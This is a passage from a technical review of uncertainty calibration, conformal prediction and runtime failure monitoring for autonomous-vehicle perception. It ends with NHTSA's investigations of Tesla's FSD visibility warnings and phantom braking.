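The constants T and s come from normal held-out data. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the temperature can change by at most a fraction γ, which is 20% for confidences. With T = 2, the temperature ranges from 1.6 to 2.4, so a box's stated confidence of 0.9 is corrected to between 0.71 and 0.80, however unusual the input. This limit prevents extreme corrections but also keeps the method from responding fully to a severe failure. For position variances, γ is 30% on the camera detector and 15% on the lidar detector, so density can widen σ by at most 14% and 7%, respectively.

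The researchers also built a density-aware isotonic regression, which adds a weighted density term to the confidence before fitting the steps. These are the detection calibration errors (D-ECE) when they fitted a separate correction for each class:

| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 13.4% |
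| Density-aware temperature scaling | 5.8% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Density-aware isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary isotonic regression. Its error more than doubled on corrupted camera images and nearly quadrupled on corrupted lidar data, but remained far below the uncorrected error. Adding density removed only another 0.2 points. Two methods that build calibration into training had higher error on the camera (9.3% and 9.6%) than no correction.

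Density helped more with the location-aware error, LaECE. On corrupted data, it reduced the error of isotonic regression from 24.3% to 22.2% for the camera and from 11.1% to 9.3% for lidar. The 9.3% figure is uncertain because the published results for the individual corruptions average 7.9%. Density also improved the position variances. On corrupted lidar data, their miscalibration area was 6.4% uncorrected, 5.3% with ordinary scaling and 4.0% with density.

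The most convincing result comes from testing the camera detector in Singapore after training and calibrating it on drives in Boston. D-ECE was 10.1% uncorrected, 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with the density-aware version.

In fog, ordinary isotonic regression had the lower D-ECE on both detectors, at 5.9% versus 6.9% for the camera and 6.4% versus 7.0% for lidar. When the researchers simulated spatial misalignment, using density raised the lidar's miscalibration area from 7.6% to 8.9%, perhaps because a shifted object can still have familiar features. They tested the two detectors separately, so it's unclear whether the correction would work on fused output.

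### Adjusting the interval while driving

Gibbs and Candès proposed a way to do without exchangeability altogether. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a running miss rate α_t, uses it to choose the width of the interval at time t, and then updates it:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate and γ is the step size. The error err_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises α_t by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the miss rate settles at one in ten.

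Gibbs and Candès proved that after T frames, whatever the data, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

With their settings this is 181/T, or half a percentage point after an hour at ten frames a second. However, coverage holds only on average over the stream, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as a weaker guarantee than the original.

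A foggy minute contains 600 frames, and by the same algebra there can be up to 262 misses in any single minute, or 44%. A long clear stretch beforehand makes misses in the fog more likely. Errors in clear air are small, so the method narrows its intervals until one in ten of those errors falls outside, and the car enters the fog with its intervals at their narrowest.

Suppose α_t is 0.1 at that point and every foggy frame is a miss. After 23 misses, or 70 metres of travel, α_t drops below zero and the interval becomes infinite. An infinite interval always contains the true value, which keeps the long-run average correct, but a planner can use it only as a signal that perception has failed. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row would be enough, but a few chance misses in clear air would then have the same effect.

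All of this assumes that the true value is available before the next frame. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on daily stock prices, where the true value is known a day later, but a moving car rarely gets an exact measurement of where the other vehicle was.

### Substitutes for the true position

A car could use its own later frames as labels, as Rabiee and Biswas do when they train their error predictor. If a reading from 20 metres away corrects one from 62 metres, the label arrives 1.4 seconds, or 14 frames, late at 110 km/h. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that if each label arrives τ frames late, the method behaves like τ separate copies of itself, each of which gets only one frame in τ. The bound on the miss rate's distance from its target grows to 181τ/T, so with a 14-frame delay, the miss rate could still be 7 percentage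 points off after an hour, instead of half a point.

El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the process's memory, the time over which its errors stay related. If errors in neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation across 14 frames is 0.23, so a label that late provides little information about the current error. In their simulations, the ratio of delay to memory predicted performance well when the errors themselves persisted. It was much less useful when the process switched between calm and noisy states, which is more like patchy fog. They also report the worst coverage in any window of 100 or 250 steps, which would reveal poor coverage during a minute of fog.

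*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for labels that arrive after irregular delays, up to a fixed limit, though its experiments use only the shortest delay. On the road, some labels would never arrive, because a later frame provides a label only if the detector eventually finds the object. Vehicles it never detects are therefore missing from the record.

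A second sensor can supply a label immediately, but the label has errors of its own. Suppose the detector's and the second sensor's errors each have a σ of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two readings has a σ of 1.4 metres, so intervals based on it are too wide, which is the safer error. If fog affects both sensors and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the σ of the difference is only 0.45 metres. Intervals meant to contain the true position 90% of the time then contain it only 54% of the time.

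Engineers can also score a tracker's prediction against the next reading, as in the NIS test. In a 2026 robotics forum thread, *Has anyone tried conformal prediction for sensor gating in a nav stack?*, one contributor warns that a fixed threshold probably won't work outdoors and suggests recalibrating continuously. Even then, the intervals would cover the sensor's next reading, not the vehicle's true position.

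*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona et al., 2026) assumes that the system gets no feedback on whether its predictions were right. In occasional rounds, it requests the correct label and makes no prediction. It picks these rounds at random, so the labels are a fair sample. Over T rounds it needs about T^(2/3) queries, which is about 1,100 frames, or 3%, for an hour of driving at ten frames per second. The method suits systems that can pass difficult cases to a person or a stronger model, which a car on a motorway cannot do within a tenth of a second.

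### The dual-threshold method

*Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with a rule for abstaining, and reports an AUROC of 0.995 for recognising unreliable predictions. The conformal threshold is derived from the scores of held-out examples, where each score is −ln p and p is the probability the network gave to the true class. At run time, the system forms a set of every class whose score is below this threshold. It abstains when −ln p is above a second threshold, chosen to separate reliable from unreliable predictions as well as possible.

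The 0.995 comes from ImageNet, a collection of general photographs, with heavy simulated rain added. On the other camera dataset, CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs, the figure ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. The lidar tests used ModelNet40, which consists of three-dimensional models of single objects. Each test classified one image or object at a time, so the method has not been shown to work on fused sensor data or sequences.

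The way the paper computes the score is a bigger problem. It defines −ln p using the true class, which is unavailable at run time, and does not explain which class replaces it. It also does not define which predictions the system should have rejected. If these were the misclassified images, and the score used the true class, a high AUROC would be almost automatic. The true class of a misclassified image can never have more than half of the probability, so the score would already partly reveal which images were misclassified. The 0.995 is therefore not good evidence that a car could detect its own errors.

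When exchangeability failed, coverage fell below the 90% target, to 77.2% on CIFAR-100 with heavy motion blur and to about 84.5% in the worst case on ModelNet40. On ImageNet in fog it held at 91%, but across the ImageNet tests the average prediction set grew from 9 classes to as many as 21. The system also abstained on about half of the ImageNet photographs even under mild conditions, and on up to 63% in rain. A second threshold for abstaining is still sensible, but it should use something the car can measure at run time, such as the size of the prediction set.

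### Coverage in every condition

Ideally, a planner's intervals would have 90% coverage in the particular fog, distance and light the car faces, rather than only on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs that, without further assumptions, any method that guarantees this must produce intervals of infinite expected length. Fog density, distance and light vary continuously, so the exact combination ahead of the car never occurs in the held-out data. Those data therefore can't rule out an enormous error at that combination, and only an infinite interval is wide enough to cover every possible error.

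Statisticians can improve the correction by assuming that errors change smoothly with conditions, so that similar fog produces similar errors. This assumption is reasonable for gradual changes, but less so when a lidar suddenly stops receiving echoes.

Engineers can instead calibrate each of a few groups separately, so that coverage holds within each group. If a pooled threshold covers 93% of cases in clear air and 63% in fog, separate thresholds bring both to 90%, with wider intervals in fog. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) calibrated each manoeuvre separately in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, where "multi-modal" refers to different possible behaviours, not sensors. For a car that may turn left, turn right or go straight, their monitor gives a separate interval for how well each manoeuvre would satisfy a safety rule. A single pooled interval would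 have to span both safe and unsafe outcomes, and accurate predictions for common manoeuvres could hide poor ones for rare manoeuvres.

Each group needs enough of its own data. If whole drives are the independent units, calibrating for a 1% miss rate in fog takes at least 99 foggy drives, and a separate group for fog at night takes another 99. Coverage is still an average within each group, so good coverage in light mist can offset failures in dense fog. The car must also detect which group applies, and it keeps using its clear-air intervals until it detects the fog.

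## Deciding when to act on the estimate

An estimated probability of failure is useful only if the car has a rule for acting on it. The rule sets how high the probability must be before the car brakes. To choose that threshold, designers have to weigh the risk of being hit from behind after braking unnecessarily against the risk of hitting a stopped vehicle by braking too late or not at all.

### The threshold that the costs imply

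Let p be the probability that perception has failed in a dangerous way. Acting when nothing is wrong costs C_false, and carrying on when perception has failed costs C_miss. If acting on a real failure prevents all harm, the expected costs are:

acting: (1 − p) · C_false

carrying on: p · C_miss

Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for intervening is a probability of 0.001. Even with perfectly calibrated estimates, 999 out of 1,000 interventions made exactly at this threshold would be unnecessary, but they would still be justified because a miss is so much worse.

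At such a low threshold, the calibration errors that matter barely affect the average calibration error. Suppose a monitor correctly estimates a 0.01% risk on 99% of frames, but on the other 1% it estimates 0.05% when the real risk is 2%. Its expected calibration error is only 0.02 percentage points. But those frames contain two thirds of all failures, and the car acts on none of them because 0.05% is below the threshold.

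Ruling out such an error takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a group of frames has a failure rate below 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000 independent frames without a failure. If each drive is worth ten independent frames, as in the earlier example of correlated misses, they need about 300 drives for a single group.

A car usually has more than two options. *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents* (2026) puts three on one cost scale: accepting the automatic result, asking another sensor and handing the case over. The same calculation works for driving, here with invented costs:

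| Action | Cost if perception is fine | Cost if perception has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 999 |
| Slow down | 0.1 | 200 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 0 |

Slowing down has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.0125% and 0.45%, and braking hard has the lowest above that. Slowing down becomes worthwhile at an eighth of the original threshold, so the estimates must be accurate at even lower probabilities.

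### Why single frames are not enough

As calculated earlier, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame can mean 36 needless interventions an hour. To reduce that to one every 100 hours, a monitor that judged each frame separately would need a false-alarm rate of one in 3.6 million frames, and few single readings are informative enough to achieve that.

Requiring three alarm frames in a row before the car intervenes helps much less if false alarms cluster. If they were independent, three would occur in a row about once in 28,000 hours. Suppose instead that each false-alarm frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 36 false-alarm frames an hour then form about 18 runs, a quarter of which reach three frames, so the car still intervenes needlessly about 4.5 times an hour.

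The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, weighs each reading instead of counting alarms. For readings x₁ to x_n, the score is

S_n = Σ_t ln[ P(x_t | failing) / P(x_t | healthy) ]

The test raises an alarm when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and classifies perception as healthy when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is approximately the probability of a false alarm, and β is approximately the probability of missing a failure.

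The detector from the earlier flicker example misses a tracked vehicle in 1% of frames in clear air and 30% in fog. Each miss therefore adds ln(0.30/0.01) = 3.40 to the score, and each detection adds ln(0.70/0.99) = −0.35. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the test ends with an alarm if the score reaches 6.90, and with perception judged healthy if it falls to −4.60. Starting from zero, two misses in a row bring the score to 6.80, and a third triggers the alarm. It takes fourteen detections in a row to reach the lower limit.

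A car can't stop testing after one verdict, because fog may begin at any time. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps the same score but never lets it fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln[ P(x_t | failing) / P(x_t | healthy) ])

An hour of clear air therefore can't build up a negative score that later evidence of fog would have to cancel. The method raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. If frames are independent, the average time between false alarms is at least e^h frames. For this detector, the trade-off is roughly as follows:

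| Average time between false alarms, at least | h | Average delay in fog | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10.5 | 14 frames | 43 m |
| 100 hours | 15.1 | 20 frames | 61 m |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only about six frames of delay, because the alarm threshold h grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

The calculation again assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. If a lorry hides the tracked vehicle for one second, the detector misses it ten times and the score rises by 34, even though perception is working normally. Engineers can reduce this problem by making each probability depend on the previous frame. If half of all misses in clear air are followed by another miss, a second miss in a row adds at most ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 instead of 3.40.

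### Betting against the model

Newer tests treat monitoring as a series of bets against a model of normal behaviour. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on each new reading. A bet is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 whenever the model is right. If the model claims that the detector misses at most 1% of frames, the monitor can fairly ask for a payoff of 30 on a miss and 0.707 on a detection, because

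0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 0.707 = 1

These payoffs are the probability ratios from Wald's test. The monitor multiplies all payoffs so far to get its wealth, and raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality guarantees that, if the model is right, the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This guarantee holds even if engineers check the wealth after every frame and the frames are not independent. But the model's probabilities must be right given everything that has happened so far, so the lorry would still cause a false alarm if the model assigned only a 1% chance to a miss after nine misses in a row.

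A fixed bet works poorly on a long drive. After ten seconds of clear air with 99 detections and one miss, the monitor would have less than a trillionth of its wealth left and would have to win back the rest in the fog. A better monitor learns when and how to bet. The one in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) spreads its wealth over 300 betting strategies, and the successful ones come to hold most of it. Some of its bets leave the wealth unchanged when the strategy's predicted probabilities fall within the range that the model allows.

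They illustrate the method with an agent on a line of 13 cells. According to the model, each attempted move succeeds 65% to 85% of the time. In fact, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. The agent tries to move left 90% of the time, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs. The average time to detect the wind depended on the information used for betting:

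| Basis for the bets | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|
| True probabilities, known in advance | 130 |
| Positions of the cells, with learned bets | 350 |
| Only the probability the model gave each outcome | 1,200 |
| Separate estimates for every cell and move | 2,100 |

At ten frames a second, these times range from 13 seconds to three and a half minutes. That would be far too long for a fog bank, but the wind is a subtle fault. Each frame from the detector in fog carries more than 30 times as much evidence as a step in the wind, even for the monitor that knows the true probabilities.

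When the agent moved left and right equally often, the monitor in the third row could not detect the wind at all. Outcomes that the model rated at 25% occurred 5% of the time after one action and 45% after the other. These rates average 25%, so the model was perfectly calibrated overall even though it was wrong about both actions.

In 925 larger test cases, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% wherever the model was correct. Among 210,221 runs in which a monitor with the true probabilities raised an alarm, the new monitor missed 5.0%, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two existing types of monitor. All the tests used simulated systems with a finite number of states and exact observations, so these detection times may not carry over to camera or lidar data. Kurečka and colleagues suggest learned world models as a future application.

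### When an error is not a danger

Even a correct alarm about perception is not always a reason to brake. A detector that misses a car parked beyond the opposite carriageway has made a serious error with no consequences. An error of two metres that puts the stopped vehicle in the next lane could be fatal. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that perception fails too often for a car to start a safety manoeuvre every time. Their method estimates how much a failure adds to the risk of the car's current plan:

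1. A fault detector identifies what has failed. For example, the radar may report an obstacle that the camera has missed and the fusion software has discarded.
2. A scene generator builds a plausible alternative to the perceived scene, in this case one with the obstacle in it.
3. A prediction network samples possible futures for both scenes, and a cost function scores how dangerous each one is for the car.

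If A is the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the alternative, the relative scenario risk is

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

θ is the cost level that a share q of the perceived futures stay at or below. If the missed car is parked out of the way, the two scenes have similar costs, so R is low.

The car can estimate R only from samples, so it calculates a lower bound:

R ≥ 1 − min{q, v}/q, with ε = √(ln(2/α)/(2n))

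Here n is the number of sampled futures per scene, and 1 − α is the required confidence. To allow for sampling error, the method raises θ until a share q + ε of the perceived samples stays below it. It then sets v to the share of alternative samples below θ, plus ε. The car starts a manoeuvre if the lower bound exceeds 0.9.

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.1, ε is 0.039. If q is 0.95, θ is the level that 98.9% of the perceived samples stay below. If 3% of the alternative samples also stay below θ, the lower bound is 0.93 and the car acts. If 10% do, the bound is 0.85 and the car does not act, even though 90% of the alternative samples are worse than almost all the perceived ones. The rule limits false alarms but allows more misses. If a miss is hundreds of times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should use a much lower threshold or act on the upper bound instead.

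The researchers inserted perception failures into 100 scenarios from NuPlan, a driving dataset with a simulator, and 24 of these scenarios ended in a collision. They compared their method with two others. One used the predicted probability of a collision, and the other assumed that all road users would steer towards a collision. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Method | Collisions flagged, of 24 | False alarms, of 76 |
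|---|---|---|
| Relative risk, q = 0.99 | 22 | 5 |
| Relative risk, q = 0.90 | 23 | 19 |
| Collision probability | 22 | 57 |
| Worst-case behaviour | 23 | 71 |

The reduction in false alarms is impressive, but the experiment tested only the third step. Antonante and colleagues created the alternative scenes by adding a little noise (standard deviation 0.2 metres) to the true positions, so the method started from nearly correct positions. On the road, it would need at least one part of the perception system to have detected the obstacle. The method would suit the case of the stopped vehicle in fog if the radar had detected the vehicle, but not if every sensor had missed it. The researchers left combining and testing all three steps to future work.

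The method's guarantee also does not cover the best setting, q = 0.99. Adding ε gives 1.029, but the share of samples below a cost level cannot exceed 1. Under the published formula, the lower bound would be zero and the alarm would never sound, so the software must have used a substitute for θ. A valid bound at this setting would need at least 15,000 samples per scene. The calculation already took 0.29 seconds on average with 1,000 samples, and a car at 110 km/h travels 9 metres in that time.

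### Holding back and slowing down

The simplest rule is to act only when confidence is high. Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, designed such a rule for a device that steadies the movements of people with tremor or ataxia. A recurrent network predicts the person's next action, such as reaching or pouring, from gaze, hand positions and the scene. The network was right only 40% of the time, and its average calibration error was 0.40, which isotonic regression reduced to 0.04.

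The device acts when the calibrated confidence is at least τ, and otherwise holds back. If the calibration error above τ is at most ε, then

share of actions that are correct ≥ τ − ε

The 0.04 can't be used directly as ε, because it is an average over all confidence levels and the error above τ could be larger.

Gaus and colleagues tested the rule by replaying recordings of people cooking. With τ = 0.5, calibration by temperature scaling raised the share of correct actions from 62% to 80% but cut coverage by more than half. They call this a 47% improvement, which matches the relative fall in wrong actions, from 38% to 20%. The relative rise in correct actions was only 29%. In a typical cautious setting, the device would help about a quarter of the time.

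To stop the device from switching on and off rapidly, the rule uses a higher threshold for starting than for stopping and ignores further changes for a short time after each switch. A car would need something similar to avoid braking and releasing from one frame to the next. The rest of the rule is harder to transfer, because the assistive device follows the person's movement when it withholds assistance, and a car at 110 km/h has no such harmless default.

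A car can slow down by degrees, however. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a real driverless racing car, on tracks marked out with cones. A camera network classified the road ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. It was a random-set network, which can assign belief to a set of classes, such as "medium or hard left", without dividing it between them. On test images, it was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. The entropy of its prediction determined the car's speed:

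| Entropy | Share of requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Throttle cut |

These thresholds are surprisingly tolerant. Entropy over seven classes can't exceed 2.81 bits. If the network split its probability evenly among four road layouts, the entropy would be 2 bits and the car would keep going at full speed. When the network misclassified a hard right turn as an easy left, the average entropy was 2.31 bits, which would slow the car by only a fifth.

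On a regular track, the car slowed mainly in the tighter or more ambiguous sections. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, its speed repeatedly dropped close to zero. Manchingal and colleagues published the speed traces but no lap times or counts of how often the car left the track, so the effect of slowing down on safety and performance is unknown. A speed limit based on stopping distance, like the 83 km/h calculated earlier for a 50-metre detection range, would be easier to justify than one based on entropy.

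### Planning around the uncertainty

A planner can also use uncertainty to choose a path. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, estimate for each point on a map around the car the probability d that it is drivable. They combine this with its entropy H, which is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when d is 0.5:

safety score = d(1 − H) + 0.5H

A point with d = 0.9 scores 0.71, and a point with d = 0.5 scores 0.5. The lowest score along a candidate path determines how strongly the planner favours it. Because the entropy H depends only on d, the safety score always rises with d, so ranking paths by their lowest score gives the same order as ranking them by their lowest d. The entropy affects only how strongly the planner prefers one path to another. The network's uncertainty matters mainly through d, which already averages over random variations in the network's raw scores.

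On a set of difficult real scenes, adding uncertainty raised the overall driving score from 66.6 to 69.2 out of 100. In the full system, which also learns to follow lanes, it raised the score from 67.8 to 69.7, but the route progress score fell from 84.8 to 83.3. The system estimates only data uncertainty, so a road that the network confidently misclassifies as drivable still gets a high score. The other vehicles in the test did not react to the car, so a needless slowdown could not cause a collision from behind.

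In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) account for perceptual uncertainty without changing the controller. For each camera-based estimate, a Bayesian network infers the set of true situations that could have produced it. The controller then receives the riskiest situation in the set, such as the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead. In simulated cruise control, this prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had failed, and trips took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that in the other 12, the inferred set may not have contained the true situation, which it must for acting on the worst case to be safe.

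### Keeping a way out

Any safety action can itself be dangerous at the wrong moment. A drone that loses its vision can land, but not in the middle of a busy road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, therefore have the controller keep a workable fallback ready at all times. At each step it computes two plans:

- The normal plan pursues the task using the perception system's estimates, and allows for errors up to a chosen bound.
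- The fallback plan reaches a recovery set, meaning a set of states in which the machine can stay safe without that perception system. It uses only measurements that remain reliable, such as the drone's speed and orientation.

Both plans must begin with the same action, so if perception fails at the next step, the machine has already taken the first action of its fallback plan and can complete the rest.

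In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road with safe landing areas on either side. It slowed down before the road and crossed only after finding a fallback that would take it to the far side. A controller that started looking for a fallback only after vision failed had to land the drone on the road. In another simulation, the drone lost its vision while landing. With a fallback ready, it climbed away safely, but it crashed when the controller had no fallback. Both simulations used a perfect alarm, and the researchers did not quantify the time lost by slowing down.

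For real alarms, they set the threshold by conformal prediction, using one reading from each calibration run in which perception failed. With m such runs and an allowed risk δ, the guarantee is

P(safe throughout the run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(m + 1) − shift

where the last term measures how much failures in use differ from those in the calibration runs. As with the conformal intervals described earlier, a risk of 0.1% requires about a thousand calibration examples, even with no shift. Here each example has to be a run with a perception failure, and a new kind of failure could still make the guarantee worthless.

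On a motorway, the fallback might be to brake in lane using wheel speeds and the last reliable map of the road. This works only if the car can stop within the stretch it has already found to be clear, so again it has to slow down before any alarm. A stationary car in fog is also a poor recovery state, because the next driver may not see it. Reaching a hard shoulder would be safer, but the car would have to steer there without its main perception system.

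### One alarm or the full uncertainty

Passing the full uncertainty estimate to the planner preserves information that a single alarm discards, such as whether the uncertainty concerns the lane ahead or a field beside the road. The planner can then leave more room around one uncertain object or take a different path. It can also adjust its response to the degree of uncertainty, which helps explain the small performance losses that Ryu and Miao and their colleagues measured.

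But the planner then depends on accurate uncertainty estimates for every object and location, including in the very rare cases where serious mistakes occur. If the perception network confidently misses the stopped vehicle, the planner receives confident estimates of an empty road. It is also difficult to test how a complex planner will respond to every possible pattern of wrong estimates.

A separate alarm is much easier to test because it has one output, and engineers can count its false alarms and misses on held-out drives. It can also use a different sensor or model from the planner. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) design a cautious alarm of this kind in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. They learn a range for each transition probability instead of a single value, then calculate the highest risk that any model within those ranges allows. If the true system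 lies within the ranges, the estimated risk is never lower than an ideal monitor would calculate from the same observations. This caution causes more false alarms, especially when scarce data make the ranges wide.

It is probably best to use both, as Sinha and colleagues do. Their planner allows for errors up to a bound, and the alarm handles larger ones. With a bound of 2 metres, the car has to leave more room in normal driving than with a bound of half a metre, but it needs its fallback less often. Their safety guarantee requires the alarm to sound no later than the first frame on which the error exceeds the bound.

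## Whether the warning comes in time

Real alarms rarely sound on the first bad frame, and at motorway speed the delay soon uses up the distance a car has for braking. Earlier examples assumed braking at 7 m/s² on a good surface. At 6 m/s², a more cautious figure for a damp road, a car travelling at 110 km/h needs

v² / 2a = 30.6² / (2 × 6) = 78 metres

to stop once the brakes have taken hold. Each second before that adds 31 metres. Suppose perception fails as the car enters a fog bank, and the monitor has the two-second average delay of the CUSUM example with one false alarm per 100 hours:

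| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 2.0 s | 61 m |
| Brakes take hold | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Braking to a stop | 5.1 s | 78 m |
| Total | 7.6 s | 154 m |

If a vehicle is stopped 100 metres inside the fog, a car with no detection delay stops 7 metres short of it. With a one-second delay, the car hits the vehicle at 61 km/h, and with a two-second delay, at 92 km/h.

If the fallback is a person, the budget must also include takeover time, which varies with the driver and what they were doing. Three seconds would add 92 metres to the total, and six seconds would add 183 metres. A driver who took three seconds to respond to the alarm would hit the vehicle at full speed even if the alarm had sounded at the edge of the fog. An attentive driver may brake before any alarm. The car can also slow down while it waits. At a gentle 2 m/s², it loses 22 km/h in three seconds and then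 needs 50 metres of hard braking instead of 78.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-only driver-assistance system with the driver as its fallback. A footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that FSD requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Its monitor, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls a degradation detection system, is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver.

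NHTSA began investigating in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency closed this first phase in March 2026 with a second summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). According to that summary, Tesla developed the monitor in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update to the monitor the next day.

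By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla judged that the updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

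On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more potentially related incidents. The agency is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one. An engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026), but it does not establish the alleged defect. In August NHTSA took the latest official step, giving Tesla more time to answer some of its questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). No recall or closure appears to have followed by early December 2026.

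The nine crashes can't show how often the monitor works. Drivers who got a warning in time probably avoided crashing, so those cases are missing from the count. The count may also omit some crashes. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

### The intervals the agency asked for

With NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July 2026, the agency asked Tesla for most of the entries in a time budget:

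| Interval requested | What it measures |
|---|---|
| From the obscuring condition coming into view to the system recognising it | Detection delay |
| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | Decision time |
| From first detection to any alert to the driver | Alert delay |
| From the alert to disengagement | Time allowed for a handover |
| In each crash, from the last visibility alert to the crash | Time the driver actually had |

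The last interval, from alert to impact, is the most informative. At 110 km/h, an alert one second before impact gives the driver 31 metres, less than half the braking distance. NHTSA also wants to know whether the system slows the car before disengaging, how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency also asked for any studies of how these changes affected drivers' ability to notice and respond to the alert, and for Tesla's research on reaction times. If drivers take one second longer to notice a quieter alert, they lose as much distance as they would from a one-second delay in detection.

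### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in private messages that adding ordinary radar to cameras makes a car less safe because it "reduces signal/noise". He also conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an article critical of the company, quotes the messages. The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) reported in March that he still stood by the camera-only approach.

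Musk's argument has some basis, since fusion can perform worse than one sensor when its weights are wrong. But if the system has an accurate estimate of its radar's noise, even a poor radar adds a little information. The public documents don't show whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek infers from the title that the document contains an analysis in favour of radar, but its contents are not public.

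Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. When the agency upgraded the case, it did not know which cars had the updated system. Even if the technique works well in glare, it will probably help less in fog, which removes contrast before the light reaches the camera.

### Braking for nothing

NHTSA has also investigated the opposite fault, phantom braking, in which Teslas slowed sharply with nothing ahead. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022, of which about 25,900, or 3.7%, had at least one report. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The agency identified no collisions. It closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that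 closing it did not mean it had found no defect exists.

This is the best real-world evidence here on the harm false alarms cause, and it is fairly reassuring about brief slowdowns. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose another car follows one second behind at 110 km/h, a gap of 31 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front loses 32 km/h in one second, the gap shrinks by about 16 metres. If the car in front instead brakes at 6 m/s² to a stop, the following car hits it at a relative speed of 32 km/h.

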